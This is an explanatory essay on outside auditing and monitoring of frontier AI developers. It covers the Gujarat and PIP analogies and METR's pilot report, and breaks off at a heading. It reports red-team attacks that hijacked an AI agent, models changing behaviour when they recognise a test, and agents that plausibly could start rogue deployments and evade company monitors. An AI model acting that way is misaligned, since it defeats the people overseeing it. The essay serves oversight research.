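# Third-Party Verification, Credentialing and Monitoring Alongside Frontier AI Developers' Own Safety Work

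## What outside bodies could add to a developer's own safety work

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, do most of the safety work on those models themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors test what a new model can do, build safeguards around it, watch for misuse, protect the model from theft and decide when to release it. People outside these companies have few ways to check the results. A small field of outside testers has developed, made up of nonprofit research groups, private firms and government institutes. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an American nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide.

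This field might become what Fathom and others call trust infrastructure, meaning outside institutions and shared technical systems that let people rely on a claim about AI without taking the developer's word for it. Fathom judges in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the field is growing but is not yet trust infrastructure.

An outside check complements a developer's own safety work if the developer's effort and legal liability do not shrink because of it. If either does, the check becomes a substitute, and the public may end up no safer than before, or possibly less safe.

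### Why outsiders cannot judge in-house work

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what it will do when one appears. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of these developers, describes how companies put such policies into practice. Internal teams first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

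When a developer tests its own model, it both produces the evidence and judges it at every step. In 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, along with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. In one group of tests, AI graders scored the product's answers against OpenAI's own policy on unsafe output. OpenAI reported results on two sets of test conversations and said it would soon stop publishing results for the older set and keep only the harder one. It explained the change, and the harder set is probably more informative, but OpenAI still chose the conversations, the graders, the rules and which scores to publish.

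Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give a fuller list of what the public cannot see. Published results rarely include the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. The company also gains from release. Its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early, and even without pressure a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. (Several of the 48 authors work for organizations that perform or would perform such checks, so they have an interest in the conclusion, though the facts about disclosure are easy to confirm from any system card.)

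Fuller disclosure would help only up to a point. Developers have good reason to keep some details private, such as exactly how a model might help someone build a weapon. They may also use their most dangerous systems only inside the company, where customers and journalists can't try them.

### Five terms

People in the field use the terms for outside checking loosely, but the differences between them matter. Suppose a developer claims its new model will not help a customer make a dangerous virus.

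An evaluation measures or describes some property of a model, a system or the organization that runs it. For example, biologists might ask the model 200 laboratory questions and count the useful answers. Verification is the narrower task of checking whether one specific claim is true. An outsider could confirm that the filter the developer described is switched on in the version customers use. Brundage and colleagues give the example of checking a figure for the computing power used in training.

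An audit is a structured examination of a company's systems and practices against a standard, done by outsiders with access to non-public information. Auditors might read internal test logs, interview the staff who approved a release, and compare what they find with the company's safety framework. Audits differ greatly in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels for how much confidence each audit justifies.

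A credential is a checkable statement by a recognized body that a company, system, agent or auditor meets stated conditions. One example is the safety mark that a product-testing laboratory puts on a household appliance. An AI equivalent might name the model version and an expiry date. Monitoring is ongoing observation rather than a one-time test. For example, a program could send the same virus questions to the live service every night and alert someone when the answers change.

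Even a skilled evaluator cannot perform an audit with only a week and chat access to the model, and a credential is only as reliable as the examination behind it.

### What an outsider can bring

Outside bodies could first add credibility. Developers can see the evidence but have a stake in the result, and most outsiders, though they have no stake, have little access. An independent body with access could make credible statements that neither group can make now. Customers need such statements as much as the public does, because a hospital or a bank cannot test a frontier model itself. Without a trusted check, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes an earlier case in which businesses set up such checks themselves. After a steam boiler exploded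 at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies.

Outside bodies can also add specialist skill, which would be useful even if everyone trusted the developers completely. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, on the security of ChatGPT Agent. The CAISI team included experts in ordinary cybersecurity and in the security of AI agents. It used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released product. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the team found two flaws which, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and pose as its user on other websites. The testers at first thought that OpenAI's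 other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself, and this attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

A team with only one of the two skills might well have stopped at the first verdict. The details come from OpenAI, but NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, has also credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody can say whether OpenAI's own testers would have found the two flaws before an attacker did. On the available evidence, the check complemented OpenAI's own safety work, because CAISI found the flaws and OpenAI still had to fix them.

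Outsiders may also bring methods that the developer has not thought of. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, each company using its own methods. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found some worrying behavior in two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, especially around misuse, while OpenAI found Anthropic's models weaker on some tests of whether users' prompts could get past their safeguards. The exercise put models from different companies through the same tests, although the testers were rivals rather than an independent body. A body that worked with many developers could run such tests routinely. It could notice a weakness that several companies share, or pass on a good safeguard from one company to others.

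The last reason is that developers keep changing their models and the software around them after release, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Outside bodies have done less about this than they could. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, third-party assessments were one-off, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

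OpenAI worked for longer with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI says that AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. AISI says it works with developers both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the companies improve their security. These purposes fit together well enough while the aim is to fix weaknesses, but less well if the public later wants an independent verdict on safeguards that AISI helped to shape.

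Outside evaluators are still limited by the weaknesses of the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn anything from a test about how a model behaves outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. If a test is poor, having an honest outsider run it adds credibility but little else.

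### What developers say outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions for outsiders. The first is confirmation, in which they check the developer's own assessment. They may repeat a test, examine whether it measures the right thing (a biology quiz may capture textbook knowledge but miss the ability to make a weapon), or review the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. The second is robustness, in which they apply methods of their own choosing, including attacks on the safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which they lend the developer expertise or extra staff during a busy period.

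The Forum acknowledges that each method has limits. Reviewers of a test's design will miss mistakes in how it was run, and reviewers of the written safety argument see the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation. The Forum also leaves developers in charge. They bring in assessors "where appropriate," at the times and depths they judge useful, and should give assessors only the minimum information necessary.

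The Forum states that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. It recommends supplementation partly because a developer can then call on specialists without keeping large permanent teams for every risk. This is sensible, but it is in slight tension with the Forum's statement, because outsiders then do work that the developer would otherwise have to do or go without. An expert in that role is closer to a contractor than to a check on the company, and adds skill but not much credibility.

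*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI's general statement of its policy, describes a similar approach. The company wants outsiders to guard against blind spots and "self-confirmation," and it uses them for independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and trials in which subject experts work with the model and rate its help. In one trial, it gave a panel of experts a version of the model that answers any request, even a harmful one. The experts tested it on biological scenarios they had devised and rated how much it would help a novice.

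OpenAI used a different arrangement for the release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. Few organizations outside the large developers have the equipment for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to criticize the method and results. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. This was confirmation in the Forum's sense, and its weakness is that the outsiders depended on OpenAI for all the data.

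OpenAI also published its terms for assessors. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. But the contract clause it published requires written approval before any publication and does not limit refusals to those two grounds. Even if an assessor is honest, readers cannot know what OpenAI declined to approve.

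Developers also have more control than outside evaluators over how long testing lasts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before public release, and that it received four. SecureBio cut down its assessment to fit the time available. According to a voluntary standard for testing conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power."

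### Three kinds of substitution

An outside check can replace three different things, one of which is legal liability. A developer that may have to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to take care. A certificate could weaken that reason if the law let it settle the question of fault, as some proposals for protecting certified developers would do in part. Brundage and colleagues make the milder suggestion that audits could help show reasonable care, which would still leave a court free to decide that the care was not enough. They also ask for legal protection for good-faith auditors and safety researchers, which is different from protecting developers, and they want legislators to draft it so that it leaves no liability gap.

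Private verifiers might also take the place of public regulation. There are practical reasons to give them much of the work, since most governments struggle to hire and keep people with the necessary expertise, and AI changes faster than agencies do. Brundage and colleagues accept this and want private auditors to do most of the examining, but they want governments to set minimum requirements for competence and independence, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. They fear that audits would otherwise decay into "compliance theater." Kokotajlo's complaint about bargaining power also supports a role for government, because an evaluator that the company may turn away needs a law behind it to insist on 20 days. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies promised at the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The promise was voluntary, and NPR interpreted it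 as a substitute for regulation for the time being. It displaced regulation only if the government would otherwise have regulated.

The remaining kind is the hardest to observe from outside. A developer may do less of its own testing because someone else will also test. Safety researchers in other fields have long known of this problem. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, asked why adding guards at nuclear sites might make them less secure. He named three ways an extra layer of protection can backfire: a single fault may disable every layer at once, people may slacken because they expect others to do the work, and an organization that feels safer may take bigger risks. In a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan points out that the mathematics of backup systems comes from mechanical engineering,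 where the parts, unlike people, are not aware of each other.

Sagan's example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Senior managers at the company that made the booster rockets wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the critical joint had a second seal. The cold had weakened both seals. Other scholars blame political pressure or NASA's engineering culture, so the case does not prove Sagan's theory. But it shows how two safeguards can share a weakness.

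Later work gives the theory partial support. Ghaffarzadegan's (2008) computer simulation of a guard force, in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of the three mechanisms. In a short mathematical model, *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005), every member of a team relaxes a little whenever a new member joins. Whether the team becomes less reliable depends on how much relaxing reduces each person's burden. If a little relaxation removes most of the burden, people relax no further and the extra member still helps.

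Experiments with human checkers are more encouraging than the theory. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets, as radiologists do, either alone or as one of two successive inspectors. The second inspector searched for a significantly shorter time when the first one's marks were visible, but neither inspector reduced their effort when the marks were hidden. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than people working alone. But Cymek cites an earlier study of people cross-checking an automated chemical plant in which pairs reduced their effort so much that together they checked no more than one person did.

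In Cymek's experiments, the person who slackened came second and could see the earlier result. An outside assessor of an AI company is in the same position, at least in a confirmatory review, so these findings are a reason to let assessors form their own view before they read the developer's. They are weaker evidence about the developer, who comes first and would cut back to save money and time. Brundage and colleagues expect the opposite from developers: a company that knows an examination is coming will invest in better safeguards earlier.

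### An invented example

Suppose, as a made-up example, that in-house review catches 80% of the serious faults in a new model. If an outside check then catches half of the remaining 20%, the two together catch 90%.

| In-house review catches | Outside check catches, of the remainder | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | no outside check | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 10% | 82% |
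| about 78% | 10% | 80% |

If the developer relies on the outside body and lets its own review slip until it catches only 60% of the faults, the outside body catches half of the remaining 40% and the total is back at 80%. The public gains nothing, even though the outside body has done its job as well as before.

Outsiders who reuse the developer's methods will mostly find what the developer has already found, and may catch only 10% of the rest. With in-house review still at 80%, the total is then 82%. More generally, if in-house review catches a share *p* and outsiders catch a share *q* of the remainder, the total is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. The gain over 80% disappears if in-house review falls to *p* = (0.8 − *q*)/(1 − *q*). That level is 60% for *q* = 0.5 and about 78% for *q* = 0.1, so when outsiders catch only 10% of the remainder, a drop of little more than two percentage points in the developer's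 own work cancels everything they add.

The arithmetic holds *q* fixed, which probably underestimates what outsiders would catch. A developer that slackens will leave some easy faults behind, and outsiders can find these easily too. If outsiders caught 65% of the remainder in the second case instead of 50%, the total would be 86%, and the slackening would cancel only part of the gain. If the prospect of outside review led the developer to raise its own rate to 85%, a check that caught half the rest would bring the total to 92.5%.

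The example also assumes that a fault is fixed once someone finds it. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but this made the product safer only because OpenAI fixed them, which it did the next working day. When OpenAI described that work, it did not say what share of such flaws its own testers usually catch, so the reader cannot place the episode in the table.

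## Two cases from other industries: pollution audits in Gujarat and breast implants in Europe

AI companies have used outside evaluators for only a few years, and there is little evidence yet on what makes those evaluators accurate. There is more evidence from older industries. Four economists ran a randomized experiment on the auditors who measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. A German company certified a French breast implant maker for years while the maker filled many of its implants with unapproved silicone, and the courts then took more than a decade to settle what the certifier should have noticed.

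### The ordinary audit market in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly outside audit, in response to a belief that the board's inspections were failing. Private audit firms visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

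The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues before their study that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. People in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such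 prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

### What the researchers changed

The researchers worked with the board and studied all 473 plants subject to the private-audit rule in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a treatment group for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The other 240, the control group, kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

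Plants in the treatment group could no longer choose their own auditors, and the researchers assigned one to each plant at random. A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and left a modest margin. Staff from independent engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots.

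In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the re-check by the standard deviation of the re-check readings, which measures how widely those readings vary. They then averaged the results into one score per auditor. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

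Late in the second year, the engineering colleges made the same kind of unannounced re-check at a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not know this could happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with an independent team's findings under both systems.

### What happened to the reports and to the pollution

The legal limit for suspended particulates, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. At control plants, which stayed under the ordinary system, auditors reported 93% of readings as within the limit, and most of these fell in a narrow band just below it. The re-checks found 59% of readings above the limit.

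| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Control plants | 73% | 19% |
| Treatment plants | 39% | 14% |

The re-checks at control plants also found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only protecting dirty clients would have had no reason to hide those. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking a sample.

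Across all pollutants, auditors at control plants reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks did. The treatment reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%, so some false reporting continued under the new system.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when it was working at a treatment plant. This makes it unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest firms. (When the researchers compared the same firms' reports directly with the re-checks, the estimate pointed the same way but was too imprecise to rule out chance.)

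Treatment plants also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visit. Nearly all the improvement was in wastewater. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were those furthest above the limits. Part of the measured effect comes from a few extremely dirty control plants, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers argue that those readings were genuine, since the plants had a record of violations.

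The board's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters reacted. When its own inspectors found readings above ten times the limit, the board warned of closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. A truthful report could therefore shut down a plant with a huge violation but had little consequence for one with a small violation. The improvement in the plants' behavior thus depended on the regulator's willingness to act on the auditors' reports. Even so, in each of the two years around three in ten plants filed no audit.

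### Which part of the treatment worked

The experiment cannot show how well each part would work alone, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee and faces no re-checks can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the client. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some re-checking. And random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

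Reported pollution at treatment plants had been drifting down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which hints that the pay mattered. Auditors at control plants also reported more accurately if one of their readings had recently been re-checked, which suggests that the risk of a re-check matters by itself. Neither comparison was randomized.

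Evidence from other fields is consistent with this. Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Concern for reputation can encourage accuracy. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some sign that auditors known for accuracy charged more, though this effect was plainly too weak to keep audits accurate across the market.

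The researchers estimated, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They followed it for only two years, and they note that over a longer time the people doing the re-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over from Gujarat to AI

The lesson about choosing and paying the auditor applies best to AI, because it does not depend on what the auditor measures. In any industry, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. This temptation is, if anything, harder to detect in AI, because a vague standard leaves more room for generous judgment. A developer that pays its own assessor, as Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, has to manage this problem, although the Gujarat results do not show whether any particular assessor has given in to the temptation. Rules on auditor independence,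 such as California's, target the same weakness.

Re-checks and pay for accuracy are much harder to copy in AI safety, because it has no agreed measure comparable to pollution readings. Two technicians who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit on emissions. If one evaluator finds that a model gives dangerous help with biology and another finds that it does not, the second may be dishonest, but may also have asked different questions or had less time. Whoever pays the evaluators would have no true value to score either of them against. Paying them for agreeing with each other would be a poor replacement, because it would discourage the unusual methods that are one of the main reasons for bringing in outsiders.

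Some claims about AI can still be re-checked. A second team could rerun an evaluator's test on the same saved version of the model, or confirm that the developer used the safeguards it described. This would catch an evaluator who invented results, which was the main problem in Gujarat, but not one who honestly reported the results of an easy test.

The supply of auditors also differs. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were available for a few hundred broadly similar plants. Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen AI evaluation organizations in the world. They have different specialties, so a random draw could send a biology group to assess cybersecurity. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business. An evaluator who has to learn a developer's internal systems would probably need that time too.

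Finally, truthful reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the board could close a plant. Where no authority can stop an AI developer from releasing a model, an accurate report can influence the developer only through customers, investors or public opinion. The experiment did not test whether that pressure would be enough.

### A certified factory in France

Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, was a French company founded in 1991 that sold silicone breast implants around the world. Under the EU rules of the time, its products needed a certificate from a "notified body," an organization, usually private, that a member state has judged competent and reported to the European Commission. The certificate allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants and sell them throughout the EU. Manufacturers could choose any body approved for the task, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, one of the companies in the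 inspection tradition that began with German steam boilers.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, divide the certifier's duties into three. TÜV had to assess PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. It also had to examine the file describing the design and return periodically to check whether PIP was still following the approved procedures. The law allowed but did not require TÜV to visit unannounced, have tests done during such a visit, and demand any information it needed to justify the certificate.

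TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV certified the design as well. The design file specified Nusil silicone gel, but PIP was already using a different gel, since October 2002 according to the later criminal investigation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) sets out facts supplied by the German courts, which describe a light inspection regime. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never ordered a check of the implants and, on this account, never looked at PIP's business records.

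Those records held the best evidence of the fraud. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, reports that in 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants of the certified type, as many as in the three previous years together, and bought no Nusil gel. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the computer system but did not falsify the Nusil entries. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, writing some years earlier, say that PIP forged invoices to make its Nusil purchases look normal. If that were right, the records would have misled an auditor, but the French courts relied on the criminal investigation, which found no such falsification.

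A public authority, the French health products agency, uncovered the fraud. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that the agency sent inspectors in March 2010 after PIP's implants were found to be rupturing at an abnormal rate. In two days the inspectors established that many implants contained a gel other than Nusil. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and the health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report that hundreds of thousands of women had received them. In 2016 a French court convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

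### How the courts divided the responsibility

PIP was bankrupt, so women who wanted compensation had to look elsewhere. They sued PIP's insurer, doctors, clinics, health authorities and TÜV.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sought €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV had a private contract with PIP and had not been acting to protect patients. It also found announced visits sufficient as long as nothing looked suspicious, and worried that TÜV's liability would otherwise have no limit.

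Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the rules required. The EU judges disagreed with the appeal court about the purpose of certification, saying it was to protect the people who end up with the device. A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take every necessary step. The manufacturer remained primarily responsible for the product. The judges left it to national law whether a careless notified body owed patients money, sending that question "firmly back to the national courts," as the barristers Palmer and Campbell write in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

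French courts reached conflicting rulings on whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable, whether or not PIP had deceived it (National Law Review, *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). TÜV paid €5.8 million in provisional compensation to about 1,700 women. In 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment and found that TÜV had met its obligations and committed no fault, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. France's highest court overturned the Aix ruling in 2018 (Reuters, *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*, 2018). In February 2021 the Aix court, ruling on another group of claims, became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV liable.

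TÜV fought that decision too. It argued that a certifier has to compare purchases with production only when it already has grounds for suspicion, and that the comparison was difficult because PIP bought many materials for many products and kept stocks. It also said that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. The first argument has some force, because the EU judges had ruled that certifiers need not examine business records without a warning sign, and the warning sign the French judges relied on was in those records.

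The Cour de cassation still upheld the finding of fault in May 2023. TÜV's auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had examined PIP's purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onward. In the German case, by contrast, TÜV had supposedly never seen purchasing documents. The French judges considered a year's production with no purchase of the only approved gel an obvious anomaly, which a simple question to the gel's supplier would have confirmed. It should have led to a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

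The Cour de cassation did limit the consequences for TÜV. The Aix judges had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have spotted the anomaly before November 2004. The higher court called this contradictory and sent the question of compensation to the appeal court in Lyon.

In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 each, the news agency EFE reported. The women's lawyer expects more such rulings over the next two years. Earlier awards had been advances, so this final decision came almost 16 years after the fraud was discovered.

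### What EU device law changed

The EU adopted a Medical Device Regulation in 2017 to replace the old rules, and it has applied since 2021. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices or of the production. Both steps were optional under the old rules, and TÜV took neither at PIP.

This change may not last. The European Commission has proposed a reform of the regulation, and TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the trade association of the TÜV companies, warns that the reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association is now defending the kind of visit that TÜV Rheinland chose not to make, but its members earn money from audits, so it is not a neutral judge of how many are necessary.

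### What carries over from PIP to AI

PIP's implants contained a different gel from the one named in its file, so the fraud concerned a yes-or-no fact. No such file can define a safe AI model, so even a far more diligent certifier than TÜV could not certify a model's safety by checking it against one. Many of a developer's claims, however, are closer to the yes-or-no question about the gel, such as whether customers are using the version that evaluators tested and whether a promised safeguard is running. An outsider can verify these claims if they examine the system itself.

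TÜV mostly examined procedures, which a company can ignore however good they are. An assessor who reads a developer's safety framework and interviews staff by appointment could make the same mistake. The easiest way to catch PIP would have been to compare its purchasing figures with its production figures, which it kept for different purposes. An AI assessor might similarly compare a developer's computing bills with the training runs it has declared, or its logs with the dates when it says a safeguard was in force. Unannounced access to current records would serve roughly the same purpose as a surprise visit to a factory.

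The PIP case is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. It is famous because the certifier failed, and it doesn't show how many unsafe devices notified bodies have kept off the market. PIP was also committing fraud, whereas an AI developer is more likely to mislead outsiders through optimism or haste.

The certificate never replaced PIP's own legal responsibility, and its managers were convicted. But PIP's liability was worth little to the victims once the company had no money. The CE mark had helped it sell in more than 60 countries, according to EFE. After a long delay, TÜV's liability covered part of what PIP could not pay. TÜV could pay because it is a large company and because EU law required notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state covered the risk. A small nonprofit that tests AI models for a few days could not pay damages on that scale. If courts held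 evaluators liable in the same way, some would need insurance or public backing to keep working, and others might stop.

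## METR's assessments of AI companies from non-public evidence

The records that would have exposed PIP's fraud were inside the company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tries to assess AI companies from internal evidence of that kind. It studies models that a company has not released, the company's own measurements, and logs of what its AI agents did. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools.)

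METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. In late 2025 it began a new line of work to determine whether frontier AI posed a significant near-term risk of people losing control of it. METR (2025) planned to assess each company as a whole periodically, rather than one model before its release, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. This approach also covers models that a company uses only in-house, which release testing can miss.

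METR says in *Featured Research*, a list of its publications, that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Donations fund its work. METR therefore has no fee to lose, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, but a company that dislikes one report can refuse to take part in the next.

### Agents inside four companies

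METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study published in May 2026, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used AI, how it monitored that use, and how quickly its models were improving. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

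METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (the harmful actions an agent is capable of), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). An agent must have all three to pose this threat.

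For evidence, METR tested the internal models and some public ones, and used the companies' answers, system cards and other published research. It also drew on an exercise inside Anthropic, which an Anthropic employee had proposed separately, in which METR tried to defeat the systems that monitor the company's agents. The evidence on motive probably included a record of past misbehavior. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

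METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust, meaning able to withstand serious security and monitoring efforts. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a second round of assessments for late 2026.

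"Plausibly" here means only that METR could not identify a missing prerequisite that would rule out a small rogue deployment, not that one had happened or was likely. No single company could have published this finding about the industry, since none can inspect its rivals' internal models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. That may well be right, since few other studies had comparable access. But METR also acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account.

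The companies could not block the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit some reports for approval. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits after they commented. However, the companies could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, nothing they removed was important to its conclusions. METR itself decided what was important, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. The companies had some interesting supporting details removed without any note in the text.

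Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also have left the pilot without public notice. All four named companies stayed, but a company with something to hide could have joined, seen the direction of the questions, and withdrawn without readers knowing. This weakness would matter more in later rounds, once companies can better predict what an assessment is likely to find.

METR says its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and none of these choices makes them wrong, but without comparisons a customer cannot use the report to tell careful developers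 from careless ones.

### Six days at OpenAI

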